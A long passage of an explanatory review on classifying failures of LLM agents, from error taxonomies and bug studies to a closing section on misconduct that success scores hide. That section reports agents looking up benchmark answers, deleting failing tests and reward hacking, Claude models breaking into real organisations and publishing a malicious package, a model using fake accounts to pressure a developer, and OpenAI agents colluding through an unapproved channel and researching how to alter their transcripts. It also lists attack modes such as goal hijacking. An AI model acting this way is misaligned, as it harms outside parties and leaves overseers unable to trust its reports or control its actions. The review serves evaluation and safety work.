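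Deshpande and colleagues then gave eight models the traces and the taxonomy and asked them to find the errors. The table shows results for five. The category score is F1, which combines the share of a model's error reports that are correct with the share of real errors it finds. A perfect score is 1. "Both" requires the right category in the right place.

| Model | GAIA: category | GAIA: location | GAIA: both | SWE-bench: category | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: both |
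|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.15 | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 37.2% | 10.0% | 0.21 | 6.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 0.30 | 53.5% | 9.2% | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 20.4% | 4.7% | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |

The headline score of 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is roughly the simple average of its two combined scores. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the traces. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, with some exceeding two million, and all the scores tended to fall as traces got longer. Scores also varied widely by category. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on goal deviation, while nearly every model scored zero on poor handling of context.

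These results date from spring 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do, although the page for *Percival*, a retired product from Patronus AI, the company behind TRAIL, still lists 11% as the best score. The results are also hard to interpret because there is no human score for comparison. No second person annotated the traces from scratch, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be disagreements that two people would also have had.

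### Errors by module

*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups errors by the part of the agent where they arise.

| Module | Error types |
|---|---|
| Memory | Hallucination, retrieval failure, over-simplification |
| Reflection | Misjudging progress, misinterpreting an outcome |
| Planning | Inefficient planning, ignoring constraints |
| Action | Format error, parameter error, misalignment |
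| System | Step limit, tool failure, environment error |

The taxonomy was applied to 200 failed traces: 100 from ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), 50 from GAIA and 50 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). Like other component labels, the taxonomy's labels work best for agents with separate modules.

The taxonomy is part of a debugging method called AgentDebug. A model first examines every step for errors in each module. It then looks for the critical error that led the run to fail, and writes feedback for the agent's next attempt. Looking for the critical error helps because one early mistake can cause many later ones, which an ordinary count would treat as separate failures.

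*AgentDebug*, the later conference version of the work, reports that the method located the critical step with 17% higher accuracy than the strongest alternative, and that the gain was 24% on a stricter "all-correct" measure. The method's feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%, for example. The project's repository gives the figure as "up to 26%", so it may be the best result rather than a typical one.

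This result is more direct evidence of practical value than new taxonomies usually come with, because the agents tried their tasks again. But the method combines the taxonomy with a search for the critical step, written feedback and another attempt, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the 13 error types contribute. A test could replace the taxonomy with a plain request to find the decisive mistake and keep everything else the same.

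### Three readings of the invented run

The web shop run shows how much the choice of list matters. The table gives one reasonable set of labels for each step that went wrong. MAST was designed for teams of agents, but several of its modes also fit a single agent.

| Step | MAST | TRAIL | By module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Plans to change the wrong module | No clear match | Incorrect problem identification | Planning, but neither type fits well |
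| 4. Runs the tests, which time out | None | Timeout | System: tool failure |
| 5. Repeats the command three times | Step repetition | Resource abuse | Planning: inefficient planning |
| 6. Reports that the tests pass, and stops | Incomplete verification and premature termination | Tool-related hallucination | Reflection: misinterpreting an outcome |

Step 3, the edit, follows the mistaken plan, so a separate label would count the same mistake twice.

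MAST has no category for the dead server and no good one for the wrong module. An annotator could stretch "disobeying the task specification" to cover the module, because the shop asked for a fix and did not get one, but the label would then fit almost any failed task. Even "step repetition" is debatable, since its definition refers to completed steps and the tests never completed.

The lists use "planning" differently, which would confuse a team comparing results across them. TRAIL puts the choice of the wrong module, which most people would call a bad plan, under reasoning and the repeated command under planning. Zhu and colleagues' scheme puts both under planning. The same trace therefore has one planning error under TRAIL and two under Zhu and colleagues' scheme.

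The three schemes explain the false report differently. Under MAST, the agent did not check properly. TRAIL classifies the passing tests as an invented tool result, though an annotator who thought the agent had misread the timeouts would choose misinterpretation of the tool's output instead. In the module scheme, the agent wrongly assessed what had happened. These labels suggest different remedies, such as a mandatory check, a clearer timeout message or a prompt to review the evidence, and the trace alone may not show which is right. Cemri and colleagues found a similar case, in which a HyperAgent editor claimed an edit it had never made. They labeled it premature termination, which does not capture the false claim.

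AgentDebug would look for one critical error in this run and probably choose step 2. With feedback pointing to the tax module, the agent might well repair the bug on a second attempt. But the server would still be down, and the agent could again report tests that never finished. Task success would improve, but the reporting that misled the shop's owner would not be corrected.

### Old systems and new failures

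Most of MAST's traces come from models that developers have since replaced. The GPT-4 family, from 2023 and 2024, produced 56% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the set, is from February 2025 and produced 20%. Two open models from 2023 and 2024 produced the rest. TRAIL's traces come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025.

The frequencies will probably go out of date sooner than the definitions. In MAST's own data, they depend strongly on the model and the system, even on the same programming tasks. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the judge found each mode.

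| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Loss of conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

With the stronger model, lost history almost disappeared. Unawareness of termination conditions also almost disappeared in MetaGPT but hardly changed in ChatDev, which suggests that ChatDev's design contributed to this failure. Premature termination became more common in MetaGPT. A developer who set priorities using the average over all systems would have been wrong about most of these combinations.

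Later work doesn't clearly show whether MAST's findings hold for newer models. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies all 14 MAST modes to teams running newer models, but only the small open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues examine about 10,000 traces from seven models and four benchmarks, but they ask which abilities the agents lacked. In *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), two engineers reviewed each of 257 unresolved runs on software and operations tasks. Most failed because of how the agent worked, for example because it validated too little or reacted badly to a failed tool. This fits MAST's emphasis on verification, but the categories differ, so the frequencies aren't comparable. Repetition still occurs, as the stalled runs in the 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues show.

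A list drawn from old traces can also miss failure modes. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) applied MAST to 881 traces of agents that help maintain industrial equipment, and let the judge propose up to two new modes per trace. The judge proposed overstated task completion in 122 cases and ineffective recovery from errors in 160. The invented run contains both. The judge may only be renaming existing modes, but the label "incomplete verification" doesn't convey that an agent falsely claimed success, which matters to users.

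New ways of building agents add some failures and remove others. *CUADebug* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the decisive evidence of a failure may be in a screenshot that a text trace omits. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that work for different parties and keep separate records. They found no counterpart in this setting for lost conversation history, conversation resets or step repetition (the most common label in MAST). They had to add other modes, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs.

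Some of the older modes keep reappearing. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists ten modes, drawn partly from MAST, that cover reasoning, control flow and action. The three control-flow modes are failing to stop, stopping too early and looping, and all three have close equivalents in MAST. Any agent that runs in a loop has to decide when to stop, so these definitions are likely to remain useful after the models in the examples have been replaced.

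## Separating symptom, cause, stage and responsibility

Suppose an agent calls a tool five times and every call fails. In one case, the agent wrote a date in the wrong format, the tool returned an error giving the correct format, and the agent resent the date unchanged four times. In another, every call matched the tool description in the agent's prompt, but the tool's owner had renamed a field the night before.

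Both runs have the same symptom and might get the same label, such as "tool error" or "step repetition". A retry limit would help only the agent that kept resending its date. The other agent needs an updated tool description.

Recording symptom, cause and responsible party separately keeps the list of labels short. With five symptoms, four causes and three responsible parties, an annotator needs only 12 labels, whereas a separate label for every combination would require 60.

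### A forerunner at IBM

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992), developed at IBM, took this approach to ordinary software. It labels each defect on several independent attributes. The two main ones are the defect type, which records what the programmer changed to fix the defect, and the trigger, which records the condition that exposed it.

Defects fall into eight types. A function defect requires a formal change to the design, an assignment defect takes only a few corrected lines to fix, and a checking defect means the program failed to validate data. The other five types concern interfaces, algorithms, timing, packaging and documentation.

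The distribution of defect labels can show much more about how a project is going than a single label can. Function defects should mostly turn up early and become rare by the final system test. In one IBM component, they had instead grown to almost half of all defects by the last period of development, which suggested that the design needed another review rather than more testing. The researchers picked this component because they already knew its development had gone badly, so the example shows that the labels could have revealed the problem, but not how often they would give a false alarm.

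Triggers reveal gaps in testing. Labeling defects by trigger showed that boundary conditions were the main trigger for a kind of memory corruption in IBM's MVS operating system. Timing, which IBM's engineers had believed was the main trigger, had triggered only 12.4% of these defects. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions would therefore find more of these defects than testing on many hardware configurations. In another project, design reviewers had found no interface defects by considering compatibility with other products, although the product interacted with many. None of the reviewers had the right experience, so the team held a second review.

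*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) does something similar for the software that developers use to build agents. It labels 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks by symptom, root cause, component and trigger. The layer that connects a framework to its models had the most bugs, about 25%, but only 47% of the fixes there came with tests. The frameworks' maintainers could use that finding without reading the individual bug reports.

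### Four labels for each failure

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to failures of agents and the systems around them, giving each failure one label on each of four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what is mainly responsible? | Agentic, non-agentic, mixed |
| Type | What went wrong? | 65 types in 16 families |
| Stage | Where in the process did it go wrong? | Model and training; understanding the goal; planning; execution; final answer |
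| Capability | Which ability was involved? | Perception; learning; reasoning; actuation (carrying out actions); self-regulation; interaction with people or other agents |

Both agents with failed calls went wrong during execution. Resending the date is a failure with an agentic source and involves self-regulation, while the renamed field is a failure with a non-agentic source and involves actuation. If an agent invents a wrong argument, the stage and capability are the same as for the renamed field, but the source is agentic and the type is tool misuse. The source is mixed when, for example, a tool returns malformed data and the agent doesn't check it.

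The stage is where the problem began or, if the evidence doesn't show that, where it first became visible. For example, choosing a bad tool in a plan is a planning failure, while giving the right tool malformed arguments is an execution failure.

The low agreement in the pilot showed that annotators needed these rules. After Li and colleagues revised the definitions, a second person labeled a sample without seeing the earlier labels.

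| Kappa between two people | Source | Stage | Capability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 failures from GitHub | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80 failures from research papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Each figure in the table measures agreement on one dimension. Two annotators will agree on all four labels less often than on any one of them, so a team that relies on exact combinations should expect more disagreement than the table shows.

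The dimensions are also less independent than they look. Of the 783 GitHub failures labelled actuation, 771 occurred during execution, so the stage adds almost no information once the capability is known. The source is more informative for these 771, as 61% were non-agentic and 39% agentic. The stage matters more for reasoning, because an agent can reason badly at any point. Of the 239 reasoning failures in the whole collection, 147 occurred during planning and 92 during other stages.

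Li and colleagues looked for evidence that the source label points to the right repair. They inspected 50 of the 771 failures and found a visible fix for 17. Developers had fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent and four of the seven agentic failures inside it. These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The match may also be partly circular, because annotators could use a visible fix as evidence when choosing the source label.

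### Papers and GitHub

The collection has 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, and the two sets look very different.

| Share of failures | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Stage: model and training | 30.2% | 6.0% |
| Stage: planning | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Stage: execution | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Capability: reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Capability: actuation | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| Capability: self-regulation | 12.6% | 11.6% |
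| Type: planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Type: external API or tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |

The contrast between research and practice is robust, since the gap of 46.6 percentage points for execution stayed between 43 and 47 when Li and colleagues reweighted the GitHub repositories or left out the ten largest. But they rightly warn against reading the shares as failure rates, so the contrast is not enough to conclude that researchers worry about planning while agents in use mostly fail because of broken tools.

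Neither papers nor GitHub issues record how many plans or tool calls succeeded, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates. People also report some failures more readily than others. A crash with an error message makes a clear bug report, but someone whose agent plans badly may just run it again. The GitHub search used words such as "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", so it was more likely to find failures that people describe in those terms.

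The rule for choosing a stage may widen the gap further. If a bug report doesn't show where a problem began, the annotator records where it first became visible, often during execution. Some planning failures on GitHub could therefore be labeled as execution failures. Statistical checks on the labels can't correct for that, or for failures that nobody reported.

The comparison with MAST doesn't depend much on whether the failures come from papers or GitHub. Types with no counterpart in MAST cover 67% of the failures from papers and 63% of those from GitHub, so the many broken tools on GitHub are not the only reason the two taxonomies differ. All 14 MAST modes have at least one counterpart among the 65 types.

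After finalizing the taxonomy, Li and colleagues used it to label 69 failures from 12 newer papers, and all but one fitted an existing type. However, the taxonomy includes general types for failures described in too little detail, which makes it easier for a failure to fit.

### Two studies of bugs

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) and *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) also separate types, causes and effects, but they examine bugs in agent software rather than agents' behaviour in a run.

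| | Islam and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,268 posts and code samples from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face | 385 faults from 40 GitHub repositories |
| Software | Agents that developers built with frameworks or from scratch | Mostly the frameworks themselves (234 faults) |
| Types | 11, most often logic bugs | 34, with dependency and environment problems the largest group |
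| Causes | 14, most often incorrect control flow | 12, most often mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software (21.9%) |
| Effects or symptoms | 14, most often a crash (60.6% on Stack Overflow, 47.0% on GitHub) | 12, most often data and validation errors (22.7%) |

The two studies don't mean quite the same thing by "cause". In one case Shah and colleagues describe, an update to OpenAI's client software removed a parameter, and requests from the AutoGen framework began to fail. They attribute this to an unstable model interface. Under the definitions of Islam and colleagues, the cause would probably be incompatible library versions or an invalid argument, which places the problem in how the developer used the interface rather than in the interface itself. Adding up causes across the two studies would therefore be a mistake, even where the names look compatible.

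Shah and colleagues also measured how well a symptom predicts a cause. Of the 28 errors in installing dependencies, 26 came from changes in other software. This is close to true by definition, as such an installation has few other reasons to fail. Odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeated steps or lost context, is harder to trace. Its most common cause was complexity in managing the agent's state, which explained only 12 of 24 cases. Runtime errors came from faults in several parts of the system. A symptom label may be enough to explain a failed installation, but someone debugging an agent's behaviour still has a lot of work to do to find the cause.

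Effects are easier to label than causes. In Islam and colleagues' study, the two annotators always agreed on the effect when labeling GitHub issues, but their kappa for the root cause was only 0.71. This advantage disappears if nobody recorded the effect. Across the GitHub material, 27% of the effects were unknown, because developers often describe a fix without saying what the bug did.

The effects in this study also illustrate reporting bias. Endless loops made up less than 1% of effects on both Stack Overflow and GitHub, yet step repetition is the most common label in MAST's traces. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since an agent can repeat steps without looping forever. But people mostly ask for help when a program stops with an error, and they may not notice that an agent repeated itself before it finished.

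Shah and colleagues asked 145 developers to rate the relevance of the fault types, and the average was 3.97 out of 5. Developers therefore recognise these faults, but the survey did not test whether they would label the same cases the same way. The researchers settled their own labels by discussion and report no kappa for them. One developer wanted a clearer place in the taxonomy for output that looks right but is wrong, such as an agent reporting success after a failed check.

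Studies of bugs mostly don't cover such failures. Zhang and colleagues distinguish bugs in a framework, bugs in an application built on it, and task-level failures, in which an agent misses its goal although the code works as intended. They study only the framework bugs. In the web shop run, the choice of the wrong module is probably a task-level failure, so a developer could fix every bug in the agent's software and still get the same bad plan.

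### The invented run on every dimension

The web shop run contains at least three separate problems and arguably a fourth. The table labels each one using the dimensions from Li and colleagues, and adds the symptom and a possible repair.

| Problem | Symptom | Source | Type | Stage | Capability | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong module | Customers still pay tax twice | Probably agentic | Planning failure | Planning | Reasoning | Make the agent reproduce the bug first |
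| Dead server | Tests time out | Non-agentic | External tool failure | Execution | Actuation | Restart and monitor the server |
| Repeated command | Three more timeouts | Agentic | Self-regulation failure | Execution | Self-regulation | Check the server after a timeout |
| False report | Claim that the tests pass | Agentic | Unclear | Execution or final answer | Perception or interaction | Compare the report with the test results |

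Each row leads to a different repair, and a single label for the run could not identify them all. But several of the labels are guesses. For example, if a misleading bug report sent the agent to the discount module, the source of the first problem would be mixed or non-agentic, and a better planning prompt might not help.

The repeated command may not be a failure. Timeouts often clear up, so trying again is reasonable, unlike resending an invalid date after the tool has returned an error describing the problem.

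The false report is the hardest to label. If the agent misread the timeouts as a pass, the problem began during execution and the capability that failed is perception. If it read them correctly but misreported them, the problem began in the final answer. The trace may be the same in both cases. The developer also can't tell from the label "agentic" whether to change the model or the harness, which could have blocked the report. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction by assigning each failure to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader.

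A trigger label like the one in IBM's scheme would record what exposed the bug, which none of these columns does. If the shop learned of the bug from a customer's complaint, the trigger would be ordinary use after release. A team that saw many such triggers would know that its pre-release checks were missing problems, whatever caused the individual failures.

### Costs and guesses

The time extra labels take depends on who assigns them. At IBM, programmers took between less than a minute and four minutes to label a defect, because they had just fixed it. Zhang and colleagues needed six person-months for the 409 bugs in their framework study, which is more than two hours per bug at 160 hours a month. Their work included reading documentation and developing the categories, so a team with a finished taxonomy would be faster. Labeling 1,000 failures would take about 67 hours at IBM's slowest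 pace and about 2,300 hours at the pace of the framework study.

A language model is far cheaper, but it has the same difficulty with causes. Islam and colleagues built an agent that labels bug reports for about one cent each. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, it matched 39.4% of the human labels on Hugging Face posts when given only the original post, and 59.3% when also given the replies that contained the solution. Newer models would probably do better in both cases, but a judge model labeling a fresh trace has no solution to work from.

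Chillarege and colleagues avoided this problem by not asking programmers where a defect had entered the process. They considered the answers opinions, whereas a programmer can describe the fix they have just made. By that standard, Li and colleagues' source and stage labels are partly opinions, especially for failures without a visible fix. Closer reading can't always settle the matter either. Raj and colleagues point out that human labels for very long logs are unreliable, and that the real cause may lie in reasoning that the model's developer does not disclose.

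Waiting for the fix before naming a failure's cause works less well for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent that succeeds after a change to its prompt might have succeeded anyway.

The extra labels have also not been proven to improve repairs. Li and colleagues say that nobody has yet compared their scheme with sorting failures by symptom alone. The argument for separate labels is strong when two causes share a symptom but need different repairs, as with the failed tool calls, but much weaker for a dimension that rarely changes what the developer does.

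A team can therefore record the symptom of every failed run, add other labels only where it has evidence, and mark the cause as "unknown" when necessary. Some of that evidence is easy to collect. For the two agents with five failed calls, a program could check each call against the tool description the agent received. If the description specifies the date format, the first agent's calls would fail this check and the second agent's would pass, so the developer would know which side to repair without anyone interpreting the trace.

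## Misconduct and shortcuts that a success score hides

Suppose the web shop agent had a working test server and deleted two failing tests. The remaining tests pass, the grader marks the run as a success, and customers still pay tax twice. A researcher who studies only failed runs would never see this trace. Zhao and colleagues labeled only failed runs, and so did Zhu and colleagues. MAST's judge labeled successful runs too, but none of its 14 failure modes covers cheating.

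An agent can also finish a task by using access nobody gave it, or finish part of the task and report that it did everything. To find such runs, someone has to read the traces of runs scored as successes and classify the agent's conduct as well as its mistakes.

### What researchers found in the logs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) introduces HAL, a public leaderboard that compares models, harnesses and benchmarks. Its builders automatically analysed the logs of 21,730 runs, which contained more than 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They found that many agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be catastrophic in a real product. The researchers also found a major bug in a harness for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, but only after they had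 paid for the runs.

Evaluators should respond to these findings differently. A looked-up answer inflates the score, so the evaluator should discard the result. Using the wrong card harms a customer whether or not the grader checks which card the agent used. The harness bug isn't misconduct, but the evaluator has to repeat the affected runs.

The scoring software can be wrong too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four errors found in public records without running any agents. Three were in HAL, whose maintainers reproduced them and disclosed them on the leaderboard within five weeks. Even a correct and announced repair can change a ranking. When the maintainers of another benchmark, τ²-bench, regraded its results, one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

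The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases like the looked-up answers, where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the real setting. An annotator can check for this by comparing what the agent read with what it should have had, without guessing at its motives. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but acknowledges that its search may have missed others.

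Tests of the finished work catch only some shortcuts. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* examines GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make software run faster. A judge model classified an average of 30% of each model's solutions as reward hacks, meaning they satisfied the benchmark's measure without doing the intended work. The correctness tests rejected many of these, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed.

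### How often agents cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, defines cheating by what the agent does, whether or not it intends to deceive. An agent cheats if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach its goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it at least sometimes, and more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the judge model that read the traces may have missed cases.

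In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers more ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table gives rates for some of the 20 models.

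| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it has a commercial interest in the field because it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

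An average over scenarios can hide very different patterns. A model that cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8%, and so would a model that cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario. The first has a specific weakness that a developer could look for, while the second has a more general one. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a developer can check which pattern a model shows.

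The rate also combines different kinds of conduct. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This damaged a colleague's work, whereas editing a scorer corrupts a measurement. A company choosing an agent may care much more about one than the other.

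*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids some of the judgement involved and makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a human or a judge model still has to spot any others the agent finds.

### Microsoft's taxonomy

Security teams have their own taxonomies, which focus on what an attacker could make an agent do. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published one of the most detailed in April 2025. The team catalogued failures from its own tests, refined the list with other groups in the company, and then interviewed outside practitioners.

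The taxonomy sorts failure modes by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are novel or existing. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker changes the system's goal. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society, for example when a system gives some users worse service without being instructed to. Novel failures, such as interference with messages between agents, occur only in agents. Existing failures, such as hallucination and bias, also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more serious in agents.

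The security and safety categories overlap. For example, an attacker who makes an agent publish patients' records both breaches confidentiality and harms the patients. The label "novel" will also become outdated, although it helps a security team see where its older checks are insufficient.

Microsoft lists possible effects and controls alongside the failure modes. The format resembles failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list the ways each part of a design could fail, work out the consequences, and decide how to prevent or detect each failure. Engineers can do this before anything has gone wrong, so Microsoft could include attacks that nobody had yet tried, whereas MAST's builders could name only failures they had seen in traces. However, some of the predicted failures may never matter.

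Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, adds seven modes to the list after a year in which the Red Team tested deployed agents. It reports that the tests confirmed some predictions, contradicted others, and revealed unexpected failures. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also gone into production, and researchers had published 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol during 2025.

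| New failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A third-party tool, plugin or prompt template contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent accepts the claim |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but acts as an instruction to the agent |
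| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases the agent's later decisions |
| Protocol or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way the agent connects to its tools |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details such as its tools, prompt structure or approval rules |

The modes overlap. A tool with hostile instructions in its description could count as a supply chain compromise or as protocol abuse, and the result might be goal hijacking. The overlap does little harm here because Microsoft calls the taxonomy a threat modeling tool. It tells developers to go through the modes one by one, asking whether each could occur in their system and whether anything would stop it, so a developer might spend a few extra minutes considering the same attack twice. In a taxonomy for counting failures, the overlap would be a serious fault.

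In Microsoft's tests, the most consistently exploited weakness was in the controls that require a person to approve an agent's actions. Microsoft describes its frequency as "very high" but gives no counts, so readers can't compare the failure modes numerically or tell how the rates would differ in systems that Microsoft didn't test. Microsoft also found that session contamination was hard to detect because no single step looked wrong, so an annotator who labels one step at a time, as in TRAIL, could approve every step of a contaminated run.

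### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes free security guidance, has a shorter list called the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes it as concise guidance for builders, defenders and decision-makers. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

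OWASP's top ten helps a security team decide where to start, but it deliberately leaves out a great deal. It also mixes dimensions. "Supply chain" describes where an attack enters, "cascading failures" how the damage spreads, and "rogue agents" what the agent has become. The list's overlap with Microsoft's taxonomy is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's original taxonomy, also served on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list.

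Both lists are mostly about attackers, but nobody attacked the agent that deletes failing tests. OWASP's "rogue agents" is the closest category. It covers agents that drift into harmful behaviour beyond their intended scope. Microsoft also acknowledges that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because the boundaries were unclear or the permissions too broad. Neither list helps an annotator much in describing what such an agent did wrong.

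### Authority, evidence, concealment and harm

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the environment was an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

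In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The company had by then scanned about 481 million transcripts.

| Model | How it treated the evidence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised that the target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Copied user data and deleted records |
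| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained away many signs that it was on the real internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake | Broke into outside systems |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost always treated the systems as part of the exercise | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort the task |

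A single label such as "unauthorised access" would fit all four cases but hide most of their differences. A classification preserves more of them if it records what the agent had permission to do, what evidence it had, whether it concealed anything, and what harm followed.

An annotator judging whether an agent had permission needs the answer "unclear" as well as "yes" and "no", because none of the prompts listed the systems that were in scope. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so clearer instructions are a plausible remedy for that incident.

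Permission to use a tool also doesn't cover everything an agent might do with it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test, in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. An annotator who recorded only whether the agent was allowed to use the internet would miss these actions.

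Instructions may even seem to invite a shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. This is a reason to record what cheating an agent had seen accepted, since the written rules are only part of the information it had.

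Evidence means the information available to the agent when it acted. An annotator can look that up, but it is harder to establish what the agent believed. Anthropic showed individual tool results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described its evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because the fresh copies did not see the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access. But that assurance can't justify ignoring all the evidence against it.

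A record of concealment should include who was deceived. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. In the AISI test, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving its code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The fake accounts deceived someone outside the test, but AISI's staff could still read what the model had done.

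OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face during a security benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an unapproved channel. About 700 of these joined the attack. The agents also researched ways to alter their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would check how they had found the answer. They apparently aimed to understand the scorer. An annotator should therefore record both the interest in concealment and its apparent target, the scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

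METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* separates overreach from deception. It includes 25 incidents with elements of both, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. A label for deception alone would group these incidents with a hypothetical one in which the agent wiped its logs, even though routine monitoring could catch only the documented ones.

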